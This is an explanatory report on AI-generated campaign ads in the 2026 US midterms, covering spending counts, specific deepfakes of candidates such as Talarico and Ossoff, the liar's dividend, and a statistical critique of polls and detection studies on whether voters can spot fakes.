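# Whether voters could recognise AI campaign ads in the 2026 US midterms, and the liar's dividend

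## The AI-generated ads of the 2026 midterms

The US midterms of 3 November 2026 were the first American elections in which campaigns and outside groups spent large sums running ads made with generative AI. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reports that one research team identified less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the 2024 cycle and more than $137 million in the 2026 cycle by mid-October. Some of the ads were plainly jokes, while others recreated a real candidate's face and voice to show the candidate saying things they had never said.

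An AI-generated ad is a political ad made or altered, wholly or partly, with generative AI, whether or not it deceives anyone. An ad that shows a real candidate against a synthetic background counts, as does one with a synthetic candidate. The narrower term "deepfake" means AI-made video, audio or imagery that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. A cheap fake misleads without AI, through ordinary editing, cropping or a false caption. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*, gives an example involving James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for US Senate in Texas. Talarico once said that the southern border should have a "giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door." His Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, and other critics quoted the part about the welcome mat and left out the lock. Tuquero notes that in 2024 people who wanted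 to mislead voters still relied mostly on such older methods, including staged pictures and real pictures passed off as something else.

The new ads raised two worries during the campaign. The first is that voters will mistake the fakes for real. Common Dreams' *'This Should Be Illegal'* (2026) quotes the strongest version of this worry, from a co-president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, who saw "no realistic way" for voters to understand that a political deepfake is fake. The second is the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by falsely calling a genuine report or recording fake. A candidate caught on tape can now claim that the tape is AI-generated, and voters who have seen many convincing fakes may believe it. Teaching voters to doubt what they see protects them from fakes but also makes false denials more believable.

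### Counting the ads

Most of the figures in circulation on AI-generated ads come from the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut that tracks election advertising. It published its first count on 28 May and updated it in September and October.

| Count | Ads found | Estimated spending | Republican side, share of ads | Democratic side, share of ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
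| 28 May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% |
| Mid-October 2026 | 220 | more than $137 million | 81% | 12% |

The remaining ads came from independents and from groups that advertise on issues without an obvious party. By October the ads had run in 34 states.

The project's staff find ads through news reports, searches for AI disclaimers, and notices from AdImpact, the commercial tracking firm that also supplies the spending estimates. Their coders, who routinely watch campaign ads, also flag any that look synthetic, and the team then confirms or rejects them. The list therefore includes only ads whose sponsors disclosed the AI or in which somebody noticed it. It misses unlabelled ads convincing enough to get past the press, AdImpact and the coders, which are the ads that matter most to the question of whether voters can recognise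 AI.

The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) calls its September total an undercount, because no federal rule requires sponsors to disclose AI and most of the ads it did find carried no label. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said in May that the team caught obvious uses of AI but missed subtler ones. His example of an obvious use was an ad from the Maine governor's race that showed a Republican candidate holding a heap of money while Barack Obama patted him on the back.

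The jump from 33 ads to 164 probably exaggerates how fast the practice grew over the summer. In May the coders had only just started and were behind on the ads already on air. By September the count included ads they had found, and they were looking for all kinds of AI visuals as well as deepfakes. Some of the 131 additions may well have been running in the spring. Still, there was clearly a boom. Travis Ridout, another director, pointed out in May that 20 of the first 33 ads had premiered since the start of April. Between early September and mid-October the list gained another 56 ads and about $57 million.

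Wesleyan's $137 million figure covers ads that sponsors "generated or enhanced" with AI. Neither the May nor the September release separates the deepfakes from the rest, so the figure doesn't measure how much was spent on deceiving people.

After the election, a higher total of $187 million appeared in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published on 12 November. It reports that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The item is a few lines long and credits Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, a journalism institute, but does not say who did the counting. It puts the total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 spending, which implies that campaigns spent at most about $60,000 in 2024. Wesleyan's figure for 2024 is under $50,000, so the new total most likely continues the Wesleyan series.

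The 90 percent figure is much more plausible as a share of spending than as a share of ads. Republican sponsors had 81 percent of 220 ads in mid-October, so to reach 90 percent by the election they would have had to add about 200 ads while nobody else added any. EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026) already gives Republican-affiliated sponsors 88 percent of the spending in October.

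The ads were overwhelmingly Republican, and sources give several explanations. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a tactical explanation from the New York Times, that AI let Republican sponsors show their opponents next to polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Shuham's Washington Post article *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (2026) suggests that Democrats held back partly because they were campaigning against data centres and would have looked inconsistent using AI. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) adds that many Democratic operatives worried about privacy. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, told Tuquero that President Trump's administration had normalised the practice by using AI imagery in its everyday communication.

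The split describes only the ads that somebody spotted. If Democratic ad-makers preferred less noticeable uses of AI, such as a cleaned-up crowd or a synthetic narrator, Wesleyan would miss more of their ads than of the Republicans'. There is no direct evidence on whether they did. Greenwood reports that in a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, which does not rely on detection, more Republican than Democratic professionals said they used AI daily. This is consistent with the count, and it would take a great many undetected Democratic ads to close a gap of 81 to 12.

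### Two percent of the spending

Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), dated 29 October, puts ad spending for the whole cycle at more than $7 billion. The $137 million from two weeks earlier is about 2 percent of that, and even the $187 million is less than 3 percent.

The two totals may cover slightly different sets of ads. Wesleyan's running total in May covered races for Congress and governor, while the AI list includes some pure issue ads and perhaps a few lesser offices, which would inflate the AI share. But Wesleyan describes the AI list as covering broadcast television, streaming television and online ads, while its overall totals also include radio, cable and satellite, which would deflate the share. "Roughly 2 percent" is about as precise as the data allow, and it counts only AI use that somebody detected.

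A far higher true share, such as a quarter, is conceivable only under a very loose definition of an AI ad. A quarter of $7 billion is $1.75 billion, so Wesleyan would have had to miss about nine in every ten dollars spent on AI ads. In the consultants' survey, 83 percent of political professionals said they used AI tools for work at least once a week, and Greenwood lists drafting scripts and cutting voiceovers among the uses. If every ad with an AI-drafted line in its script counted, the share might be anything, but it would have little to do with synthetic candidates, which are what the two worries are about.

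Spending is a poor guide to how many people see an ad. A campaign can post a video on X for free, and if the video is outrageous enough, other users and the news media spread it. A set of six ads mocking Talarico drew roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, according to Tuquero's reading of Meta's ad library, and one of them had millions of views online. Two of the three ads below became known this way, as online videos that people argued about.

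### James Talarico reads his own posts

On 11 March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of Senate Republicans, released an 85-second deepfake video online in which Talarico seems to look into the camera and read his old social media posts aloud. The Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico's words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026) describes an earlier NRSC deepfake that turned written quotes from Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, into speech. According to Dale's CNN report *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*, no earlier NRSC creation had shown a fake candidate talking so realistically for so long.

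The posts are real. Most date from 2021 and deal with race, religion and transgender issues; a typical example is "In my faith, God is nonbinary." One from 2013 is about a Planned Parenthood event that Talarico had attended as a teenager.

The ad's footage of Talarico proudly reading the posts is entirely fabricated, including his face and voice. Some of the words are invented too. Between posts, the synthetic Talarico admires his own work, saying "oh, this one is so touching" and "oh, I love this one too." Dale found no evidence that the real Talarico had ever made these comments.

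The ad was labelled, arguably for almost its entire length. A narrator calls it a "dramatic reading" at the beginning and the end. The words "AI GENERATED" appear in the bottom right corner for about three seconds near the start, become smaller and fainter while the fake Talarico speaks, then become slightly larger and darker for the last five seconds.

Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley who specialises in digital forensics, told CNN that he missed the label when he first looked at the video. He called the face and voice "very good" and the result "hyper-realistic." The only flaw he named was a slight misalignment between audio and video. "I don't think that most people would immediately know it is fake," he said. That remark is an expert's prediction about what other people would notice, and he offered no test of it, though people have relied on it as evidence.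 His missing the label is a direct observation, but of only one viewer.

The NRSC defended the ad by pointing to Talarico's posts. A source familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that "these are Talarico's real words" and that "all we have done is visualize them for voters using a modern tool." The source had no comment on the added remarks. Joanna Rodriguez, the committee's communications director, said Democrats were "panicking after hearing James Talarico's own words."

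That defence partly answers the charge of putting words in a candidate's mouth, since most of the words were already his, but it doesn't cover the asides. The video also adds an apparent endorsement. A politician may or may not still stand by a post he wrote in 2021, but a video of him beaming as he reads it to the camera in 2026 makes him appear to endorse it again. Farid similarly said that even if the posts are genuine, seeing the candidate read them "lands differently," and he thought one could reasonably call that deceptive.

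### Jon Ossoff and the farm on Instagram

Mike Collins, a Republican congressman from Georgia, was running for Democratic senator Jon Ossoff's seat. On 10 November 2025, near the end of a long government shutdown, his campaign released an AI-generated video in which Ossoff appears to address voters about the shutdown. The fake Ossoff says, "They say it'll hurt farmers, but I wouldn't know ..." He adds that people on food aid are probably not at his fundraisers in New York or California, "so who cares?"

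Little of this ad is real. The Collins campaign animated Ossoff's official Senate portrait, which shows the same pin in his lapel. The vote behind the ad is also real, in that he was not among the eight Democratic senators who broke ranks that Monday to end the shutdown, as AccessWDUN's *Rep. Collins unveils AI ad criticizing Sen. Ossoff over government shutdown* (2025) records. The campaign wrote everything he says in the ad and used an AI version of his voice to say it. The day before, the real Ossoff had issued a statement about the shutdown that focused on health insurance premiums, which he said would double for 1.4 million Georgians.

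*Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025), a column by Patricia Murphy in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, reports that the video carried a small disclaimer that it was AI-generated. On a phone, a caption covered the disclaimer, and viewers had to open the video to full screen and then click again to clear the caption.

Murphy heard about the video from a friend, who called in disbelief that Ossoff would say such things. The friend was suspicious because the words seemed too stupid for a senator to say aloud, not because of anything in the face or voice, but still wasn't sure enough to dismiss them. Murphy also thought the script was so over the top that a viewer could not quite tell whether it was real. This is only an anecdote, but the script's absurdity was the only clue either of them mentioned, and a milder script would have removed it.

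The Collins campaign did not argue that Ossoff had said any of it, or anything close to it. A spokesman said the campaign would be "at the forefront" of new tactics that "pierce through lopsided legacy media coverage." The campaign also pointed out that the NRSC and the White House had made AI videos. A few days later, in the AJC's *Ossoff pledges not to use deepfake campaign videos, while Collins digs in* (2025), the campaign said it was "very pleased our ad got people talking" about the shutdown and would keep using every legal method. The paper had asked each leading Senate campaign in Georgia to pledge not to use deepfakes that fabricate an opponent's words or actions to mislead voters, and only Ossoff's agreed without qualification.

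The "got people talking" defence treats criticism as a benefit of the ad. Dale says the NRSC reasoned the same way, expecting the message to spread further when a fake outraged viewers or a news outlet covered it. This helps explain why sponsors were relaxed about a practice that voters say they oppose. Greenwood reports that in a poll published in October by the consultants' association's foundation, 95 percent of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said.

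### Sherrod Brown won't leave the party

In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who had lost his Senate seat two years earlier, was trying to return to the Senate by defeating the Republican Jon Husted. In April 2026 a Republican super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited money if it stays independent of the candidates) released an ad set at the end of a birthday party. A very realistic AI-generated Brown sits at the table, stabs at the remains of a sheet cake and pockets a noisemaker. At the kitchen counter, a wife complains to her husband, "Ugh, he just won't leave." A narrator then says, "Party's over, Sherrod."

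The scene in the ad never happened. The ad's only fact is the one behind the joke, that Brown had lost and was running again. Shuham mentions AI notices on two ads about Talarico but not on this one, which weakly suggests that it had none. Shuham doesn't mention any visual flaws either. But viewers could notice that the scene looks like a comedy sketch or a beer commercial, which people know are staged.

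Brown's campaign called it a false advertisement "with fake images." Husted's campaign declined to comment on "ads from outside groups." When a super PAC runs an ad, the candidate who gains from it does not have to defend it. Franz, who has studied political advertising since 2000, was struck mainly by how well it worked as an ad. He thought Democrats might eventually find such material too compelling to pass up.

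Even if most voters cannot tell that an ad is AI-generated, they are not necessarily deceived about the candidate. A viewer who doesn't realise that AI made the Brown spot might take it for a sketch with a lookalike, and so come away with no false belief about Brown. A viewer who makes the same mistake about the Ossoff video believes that a senator sneered at farmers. The Talarico video falls between the two, because the viewer is right about the posts but wrong to think that Talarico sat down and boasted about them. It is much easier to test whether voters can recognise an AI-generated ad than whether the ad has deceived them about the candidate.

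### Cartoons, satire and the ground between

Many AI-generated ads were not meant to be believed. Shuham lists candidates in superhero costumes, Donald Trump in a foxhole with a rifle, and societies made of Lego figures. Democrats were more comfortable with this kind of ad. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, posted a fictional video of Trump and his top officials crying in handcuffs, and Dale describes much of Newsom's AI output as clearly fake and satirical. The Democratic example in *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) is a largely AI-made video from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's campaign for governor of New Jersey, in which his likeness boxes Trump. Viewers can tell that the fight is fictional without a detector or a label.

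By 2026, an ad could be both absurd and realistic. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, published an ad in which a lifelike Talarico wears a dress and sings a version of "My Favorite Things" about changing children's gender. Hardly anybody will think the scene took place, but its lyrics could still mislead viewers. They imply that Talarico favours gender transition for children at large, when he had said that month that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. In another ad from the same group, he rolls out a mat reading "Everybody is welcome" at the border fence, to cheers from armed men. The ad draws on his welcome-mat quotation and again leaves out the lock. Critics had already distorted the quotation in the same way with ordinary editing, and this ad added AI-generated pictures.

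Sponsors of lifelike AI ads have been quick to defend them as satire or parody. An ad from Paxton's campaign in the Republican primary showed his rival John Cornyn dancing happily with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. Small text at the end labelled some of the video as AI "satire that does not represent real events." In the race for lieutenant governor of Texas, Dan Patrick's campaign posted a video of his Democratic opponent, Vikki Goodwin, at a University of Texas football game, cheering for a "soda tax, brisket tax, happiness tax!" Shuham calls the fake Goodwin convincing. The signs that the video was fake were the "happiness tax" and, once the frame widened, an oddly shaped football field. Goodwin filed a police report, and Patrick's spokesman said the videos were parodies. By October, *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) had reported other invented scenes, including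 upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

The defence that the ad was parody depends on how many viewers got the joke. Patrick's spokesman offered no evidence on that, and neither did Goodwin's side, which assumed that people would be misled.

One of the most awkward cases was a serious Democratic ad, from Crockett's own unsuccessful Senate campaign, that showed her standing before a massive crowd. Texas reporters asked whether the image was AI-generated, and the campaign would not answer directly. An AI-generated crowd would have given voters a false picture of her support. If the crowd was real, the campaign left a genuine image under suspicion when a plain answer would have cleared it.

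## Where the claim that most voters could not tell comes from

The bluntest form of the claim is in the headline of a column that appeared on the technology news site GeekWire nine days before the election. The headline of Etzioni (2026) begins *$137M spent on AI-generated midterm ads* and continues "and most voters can't spot the fakes." Oren Etzioni is a computer scientist who founded the deepfake-detection nonprofit TrueMedia.org. Editors often write column headlines, so the wording may not be his, but GeekWire presents it as his view.

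Etzioni expected a wave of political deepfakes in 2024 and later concluded that it had not come. Others who studied that election agreed. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* quotes Paul Barrett of New York University as saying that generative AI "turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters." The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* cites a News Literacy Project tally in which cheap fakes appeared seven times more often than AI-generated content. In the 2026 column, Etzioni writes that the ads he predicted have now arrived, from American campaigns rather than foreign operatives, and he proposes a rule for labelling them. He has some credibility when he says that things have changed, because he accepted that his earlier forecast had failed. But the arrival of the ads does not show what viewers make of them.

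Wesleyan, the source of the $137 million figure, did not test viewers, so the headline's claim about voters must have another basis. The headline and the summary beneath it give no study or percentage for that claim. By late October, it could have been based on interviews with voters, polls, expert predictions like Hany Farid's about the Talarico video, or experiments in which people judged real and fake media. Of these, only the experiments measure whether people can spot a fake.

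It's also unclear which fakes the headline refers to. GeekWire illustrated the column with frames from four AI-generated ads. One is the NRSC's Talarico video, with its label circled. Another shows the Oklahoma Republican Mike Mazzei hugging Hillary Clinton under the words "Clinton Lover." The third shows Peggy Flanagan, a Minnesota Democrat, in front of a pile of cash, and the fourth shows Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, walking beside Governor Kathy Hochul. A mayor walking with a governor is a more plausible scene than a politician posing with a pile of cash, so the same voter could easily spot the Flanagan ad and miss the Mamdani one. Whether voters can spot "the fakes" therefore depends heavily on which ads they are shown.

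### Interviews with Georgia voters

CBS News' *Can you spot an AI political ad?* reports that most of the voters CBS's Atlanta station spoke with on a Monday said they could not tell when a political ad used AI, which is very close to Etzioni's headline. The summary does not give the number of voters or any location more exact than Georgia. Election Day was a Tuesday, so the station was not interviewing people as they left the polls on Election Day.

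If the sentence is repeated without saying whom the station spoke with and without the words "said they," it becomes "most voters could not tell," which is a claim about the whole electorate.

Suppose the reporters had talked to ten people and seven had said they could not tell. Even if the ten had been a random sample of Georgia voters, that result would be compatible with any true share from about 35 to 93 percent. People who stop for a television crew are not a random sample, because they have time to spare and don't mind cameras. The producer then chooses which of them to broadcast.

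A handful of interviews can show that a reaction exists and how people explain it, and a pollster could use the answers to write better questions. Georgia was a good place to ask because the video of the fake Ossoff mocking farmers had already circulated there. Capital News Service, a student news agency at the University of Maryland, describes another video from the Collins campaign in which Ossoff appears to pledge loyalty to Chuck Schumer. But someone who has heard about these videos may say "I can't tell any more" without having misjudged an ad.

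For some ads, "I can't tell" is the right answer. The question was whether an ad used AI at all, and a synthetic narrator or a few faces added to a crowd would count. Wesleyan's coders watch campaign ads for a living and still miss subtle uses. Voters who admit they miss them too may have a more accurate sense of what viewers can detect than voters who claim to catch everything.

The rest of the CBS headline reads "Georgia voters say it's getting harder to tell." They may well be right, since the tools have improved a great deal, but voters asked once about a trend can only give their impression of it. Measuring the trend would require giving comparable voters comparable tests at different times.

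### Forty percent, then forty-three

A larger number came from a poll by Scripps News and its polling partner, the data company Talker Research. Scripps published the result at 8 a.m. Eastern time on 14 October in Rafferty (2026), *40% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*. A little over an hour later, the copy on the website of FOX 17, a station in West Michigan, had 43% in its headline instead. Both copies still have "40" in their web address, so the later figure is most likely a correction, and 43 percent is the better one to use.

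The two figures may also differ because they describe different groups. Both headlines refer to voters, while the summary on both copies refers to "many Americans." A poll of adults usually includes people who are not registered to vote, so the share among all adults can easily differ by three points from that among voters.

The difference between 40 and 43 percent is unimportant for most purposes, because a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points either way. Neither figure is a majority. Anyone who cites this poll as evidence that *most* voters were fooled also needs to argue that the true share is higher than the share who said so.

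The summary describes people as "confused or even fooled," but being confused is different from being fooled. A voter who watches the Sherrod Brown birthday ad and wonders whether it is real is confused, while one who is sure that Brown was at the party is fooled. If the same survey answer covered both, the figure would include many people who never held a false belief.

"Fooled" can also mean either failing to notice that an ad used AI or believing that the events it showed really happened. Capital News Service describes an ad against Virginia's redistricting referendum in which an AI-generated woman who looks like Governor Abigail Spanberger burns down a barn. Some viewers may have taken her for an actress without believing that the governor had burned down a barn. Whether they would tell a pollster that the ad fooled them depends on how they understood the question. Technical words make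 such questions harder to interpret. In a 2023 Pew survey cited by The Washington Times (2026), nearly six in ten Americans were not sure what a deepfake was.

Differences by party would be hard to interpret even with perfect wording. Republican sponsors made about four-fifths of the ads Wesleyan found, and many of them attacked Democrats. Republican viewers might have been more willing to believe these ads, while Democratic viewers might have been more likely to check them, learn that they were fake and get angry, which would make Democrats who had been fooled more likely to report it. A higher figure among Democrats could then mean that more of them were fooled or that more of them found out. Subgroups also have wider margins of error. If a third of a 1,000-person sample belongs to one party, the margin for that party is more than five points.

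Even accurate answers to "has an AI ad fooled you this campaign?" would be a poor measure of how often voters fail, because one mistake in months of viewing is enough for a yes. If a voter correctly recognises nine in ten AI-generated ads, and each ad is an independent chance of a mistake, the probability of at least one mistake after ten ads is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. In an electorate of such voters, nearly two-thirds could truthfully say that an AI ad had fooled them, even though their hit rate, the share of fakes they correctly called fake, was 90 percent.

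### Doubts that came before the ads

Pew Research Center instead asked Americans how confident they were that they could spot AI-made material. More than half lacked that confidence, according to Capital News Service's report on the study, which Pew published in September 2025. That majority fits the words "most voters" better than the Scripps figure does, but the survey wasn't limited to voters or campaign ads. The study also came out two months before the Collins campaign released its farm video and half a year before the NRSC's Talarico ad, so the answers cannot be a reaction to either.

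Confidence is a weak guide to ability, since unsure people can judge well and a favourite trick can make others wrongly confident. Loreben Tuquero, who covers AI and misinformation at PolitiFact, told Capital News Service that signs of AI video include a short length, generally around eight seconds, and teeth and hands that may look wrong. The Talarico video ran for 85 seconds, and the only flaw Farid named was a slight mismatch between sound and picture. A viewer who trusted these tips might feel more confident and still think that video was real. Tuquero also advised people to dig deeper whenever something seems untrue or provokes a strong emotion, which will stay useful longer than advice about teeth.

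Polls about worry are even further from measuring ability. Capital News Service reported that before the 2024 election, 82 percent of Americans told Pew they were at least somewhat concerned about AI being used for fake information about the presidential candidates. AI fakes turned out to be a minor part of the misinformation, so such widespread worry evidently doesn't require many fakes.

Reports of exposure raise a similar difficulty. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Polling shows most voters say they’ve been exposed to AI misinformation* describes a Morning Consult poll of 2,001 registered voters, conducted from 16 to 19 October 2024, in which most said they had come across AI misinformation. The group, which campaigns on AI policy, welcomed voters' awareness but was concerned about the amount of AI misinformation, which its president said was "everywhere."

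The voters may have been right. A single fake that spreads widely can reach most of the country, so a majority could have been exposed even if there were only a few. They may also have mistaken some of the far more common cheap fakes for AI, which the poll had no way to check. Respondents were reporting what they believed they had recognised as AI misinformation, so anyone completely taken in would have had nothing to report.

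### What a fooled voter can report

The same problem affects every poll that asks people whether AI ads fooled them. To answer yes, a voter must have believed a fake and later learned that it was one. Suppose 100 viewers believe a deepfake and 40 of them later find out. A poll of all 100 would count at most 40, because the other 60 still think they saw a real recording and will sincerely answer no. Some of the 40 may also have forgotten, or may not want to admit it to a pollster.

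People who believe a fake ad are more likely to find out if it makes the news. The Ossoff and Talarico videos became national news, so people who had believed them had a fair chance of reading a correction. Reporters may never cover an unlabelled ad in a small race, and most of the ads Wesleyan had found by September carried no label. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a survey of consultants in which 20 percent of Republicans and 11 percent of Democrats thought it ethical to produce an ad entirely with AI without telling the public.

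Such a poll therefore partly measures how well the press and the labels exposed the fakes. If the fakes became more convincing and fewer people learned they were fake, the share of people who say they were fooled could fall even as the share who actually were fooled rose.

Voters may also err in the other direction, by deciding that a genuine ad is AI and counting it among the ads that fooled them or nearly did. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the political scientist Sarah Kreps says that constant vigilance is tiring and leads people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise. Jasmine Crockett's ad with the huge crowd shows how hard it would be to correct for this. A Texan who first believed in the crowd and later decided that AI had made it might tell a pollster that an AI ad had fooled them. Her campaign would not say whether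 the image was AI-generated, so the pollster could not check that answer.

A little algebra shows how much these errors matter. Let F be the share of voters whom an AI ad really fooled, d the share of those voters who found out and say so, and w the share of all other voters who wrongly say that an AI ad fooled them. The share P that the poll records is then

P = F × d + (1 − F) × w

If P is 43 percent, and 60 percent of fooled voters report it while 5 percent of the others wrongly do so, the true share of voters fooled is about 69 percent. If those rates are 90 percent and 30 percent instead, the true share is about 22 percent. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for the Scripps poll. Both pairs produce the same 43 percent, but "most voters were fooled" would be true only under the first.

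The undercount seems more likely to be the bigger error for convincing deepfakes that received little coverage, because hardly anyone would have found out they were fake. For the famous ones, which half the country heard were fake, either error could be bigger.

### Feeling unsure, being fooled and failing a test

People often confuse three claims: that voters feel unsure, that voters say AI ads fooled them, and that voters fail when tested. There is good evidence that voters feel unsure, mainly from the majority Pew found, with a little support from the CBS interviews. The Scripps poll supports the claim that a large minority say AI ads fooled them, though it is unclear what respondents took "fooled" to mean. To show that voters fail, a researcher has to present them with ads or recordings of known origin, including genuine ones, and score their answers.

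None of the three implies the others. A voter who has stopped believing any political video might feel unsure about everything, even though no AI ad has fooled her all year. She would get a perfect score on a test made up only of fakes. On a test with equal numbers of fake and genuine clips, she would get half the answers wrong, because she would call every clip fake. A voter who believes whatever he sees would also get half wrong on the mixed test, but he might tell Pew that he was confident and tell Scripps that no AI ad had ever fooled him.

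Studies that show people real and fake videos come closer to testing the claim in Etzioni's headline. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports that viewers in a Utah Valley University study rated deepfakes at least as credible as real videos. But a viewer who rates a video as credible may not have considered whether AI made it. "Can't spot the fakes" is a claim about how often people correctly judge whether something is AI-made, and neither Pew nor Scripps asked respondents to make that judgement about an actual ad.

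## How well people tell real from AI-made when tested

In a detection test, researchers show people genuine and AI-made clips in random order and ask whether each one is real or fake. The hit rate is the share of fake clips that a viewer correctly calls fake, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine clips that the viewer wrongly calls fake. Both rates are needed to judge how well someone tells real from fake, because a voter who calls every political video fake would catch all the fakes but also get every genuine clip wrong.

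Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, combines the two rates. It assumes that every clip seems fake to some degree, that AI-made clips seem more fake on average, and that viewers answer "fake" whenever a clip seems fake enough to pass their personal cut-off. Discernment (d') is the difference between how fake AI-made and genuine clips seem on average. Bias (c) describes where the viewer sets the cut-off.

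d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The z of a percentage is the point on a bell curve with that percentage of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The z of 50 percent is therefore 0, the z of 84 percent is 1, and the z of 16 percent is −1. A viewer with a d' of 0 cannot tell fakes from genuine clips, while one with a d' of 1 and no bias gets 69 percent right on an even mix of the two. A positive c means the viewer leans towards answering "real", and a negative c means the viewer leans towards "fake".

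A viewer can catch more fakes without being better at telling fake from real. A hypothetical viewer, Ana, calls 60 percent of the fakes and 40 percent of the genuine clips fake. Her d', which measures how well she tells the two apart, is about 0.51, and her c, which measures bias toward one answer, is 0. Ben, also hypothetical, is more suspicious and calls 75 percent of the fakes and 60 percent of the genuine clips fake. He would look like the better detector in a news story that reported only hit rates, but his d' is slightly lower than Ana's, at about 0.42, and his c of about −0.46 reflects a bias toward answering "fake".

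Unlike campaigns, tests usually contain as many fakes as genuine clips. AI-generated ads took roughly 2 percent of the spending, so suppose Ana watches 100 ads, 2 of them AI-made. She flags about 1 of the 2 and about 39 of the other 98, so about 1 of the 40 or so ads she suspects is AI-made. Ben flags about 60, of which 1 or 2 are AI-made. A viewer who flagged none would be right about 98 ads.

For half of Ana's suspicions to be correct, her false alarm rate would have to fall from 40 percent to about 1.2 percent. A larger share of her suspicions would be correct if AI-made ads were more common. If 20 ads in 100 were AI-made, which is conceivable for somebody following the Texas Senate race on X, Ana would flag 44 and be right about 12 of them.

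### Current video generators

The test closest to campaign material is *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026). Its clips show one person speaking to a webcam, at a podium or in a studio interview. For each of 271 genuine videos, a language model described the scene, and the team gave the description to recent video generators, including Google's Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and Grok Imagine. With some generators, they also made versions that start from the genuine video's first frame. An estimated 118 student volunteers, mostly from technical universities, then judged five-second clips without sound.

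The students caught 52.6 percent of the fakes and accepted 76.0 percent of the genuine clips, calling the other 24 percent fake. If they had been unable to tell the difference, they would have called fakes and genuine clips fake at the same rate. The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore," is therefore too strong. The paper also describes 52.6 percent as near chance, but 50 percent is the chance level for someone flipping a coin, who would also call half the genuine clips fake. The students' rates work out to a d' (ability to discriminate) of about 0.77 and a c (response bias) of about 0.32, which means weak discernment and a clear lean towards believing clips were genuine.

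Detection rates varied widely by model. Viewers caught 76.5 percent of the clips from Grok Imagine, 58.5 percent of those from Kling 3.0 and 47.5 percent of those from Veo 3.1. When LTX 2.3, an open model, worked from a genuine first frame, viewers caught only 25.2 percent of its clips. They mistook genuine footage for AI at almost exactly the same rate, so they could not tell the two apart. The Collins campaign's video of Jon Ossoff also started from a genuine picture, his official portrait.

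The same students also judged fakes from two other collections, made up largely of face swaps, lip-synced clips and other altered faces. They caught 74.5 percent of the fakes in one collection and 69.8 percent in the other, and mistook real clips for fakes about as often as before. Because the viewers were the same and all the clips were silent and equally long, this is good evidence that fully generated scenes are harder to recognise than the kind of deepfake that most earlier research used.

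*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has the more representative sample. In November 2025, it tested 973 American adults recruited to approximate the population in age, gender and race. Each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them genuine and half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants correctly identified 61.5 percent of the AI-made clips and 63.5 percent of the genuine ones. Their average d', a measure of how well they told the two apart, was 0.66, where 0 is chance. They showed almost no bias towards answering "real" or "AI-made".

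The top quarter of viewers averaged 82 percent correct and the bottom quarter 45 percent, although the bottom quarter had expected to get 59 percent. Much of the gap between the two groups is probably luck, so a high score on one short quiz is weak evidence of ability. If all viewers had equal ability, their scores on 18 clips would still have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 14.

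A smaller test suggests that how a clip is generated matters as much as the model's age. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 clips without sound. Viewers recognised 79 percent of the clips that software had animated from a still image, but only 43 percent of those that Veo 3 had made from text. They also called 36 percent of the genuine clips fake, so they could barely tell the Veo clips from real ones. Shykula and colleagues found the opposite with LTX, where fakes that started from an image were harder to recognise. The two teams used different software versions and different scenes, and whether a clip was animated from a photo is evidently not a reliable guide to how convincing it is.

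### A single video and no warning

All those viewers knew that some clips would be fake. In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) instead told 632 Americans that the study was about how people form opinions after watching short videos. Each person watched one video arguing for or against a fictional ballot measure on housing. The video was either genuine or a deepfake that students at Utah Valley University had made with publicly available tools. The researchers told participants only afterwards that the video might have been AI-generated, then asked whether they thought it was.

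In the Utah study, 16.4 percent of those who had seen a deepfake called it one, 58.7 percent thought it was real, and the rest were unsure. The 16.4 percent isn't comparable with the 52.6 percent in the student test, because the students had no "unsure" button. Across everybody in the Utah study, 19.3 percent answered "deepfake", so people must have called genuine videos deepfakes more than 19.3 percent of the time, which is more often than they identified actual deepfakes. KSL adds that viewers recognised the genuine videos as authentic only half the time.

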